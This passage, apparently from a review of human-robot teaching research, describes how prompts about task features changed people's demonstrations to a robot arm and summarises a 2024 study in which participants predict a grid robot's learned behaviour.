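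The prompt changed how people taught. Most reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after watching the robot's movement they often misidentified what it had failed to learn. After the prompt, they also controlled the other features less tightly. In the task about distance from people, distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much after the prompt as with no guidance. A program that ignores where people focus their attention would infer that the laptop matters less, which may be why these demonstrations did not help without the weights.

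In this study, people did not need to understand much about the robot to teach it better. There were four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. The researchers told everyone all four at the start and repeated them before each kind of request, so the prompt only had to remind people of one. It gave no weight or expected amount, so nobody had to interpret a quantity.

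Even so, participants understood the prompt in opposite ways. Some took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer than they had without the prompt. Others moved it as far away as possible. As a result, the arm's distance from the laptop varied about twice as much between participants as it did without guidance, and its distance from people varied more than four times as much. On average, the distance named in the prompt barely changed. The explanation was correct and drew attention to the right feature, but it didn't make clear what to do about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

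The study did not ask people to predict what the robot would do, so it can't show how well they understood what it had learned. An in-person study by Gu, Croft and Kulić, *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), does. Participants give a robot five demonstrations of how to reach a preferred goal on a grid where moves sometimes go wrong. They later predict its action from five random positions, rate their certainty from 1 to 7, and predict whether it will end at the preferred goal, the other goal or neither. These answers let researchers identify someone who teaches the robot well but misunderstands what it learned.
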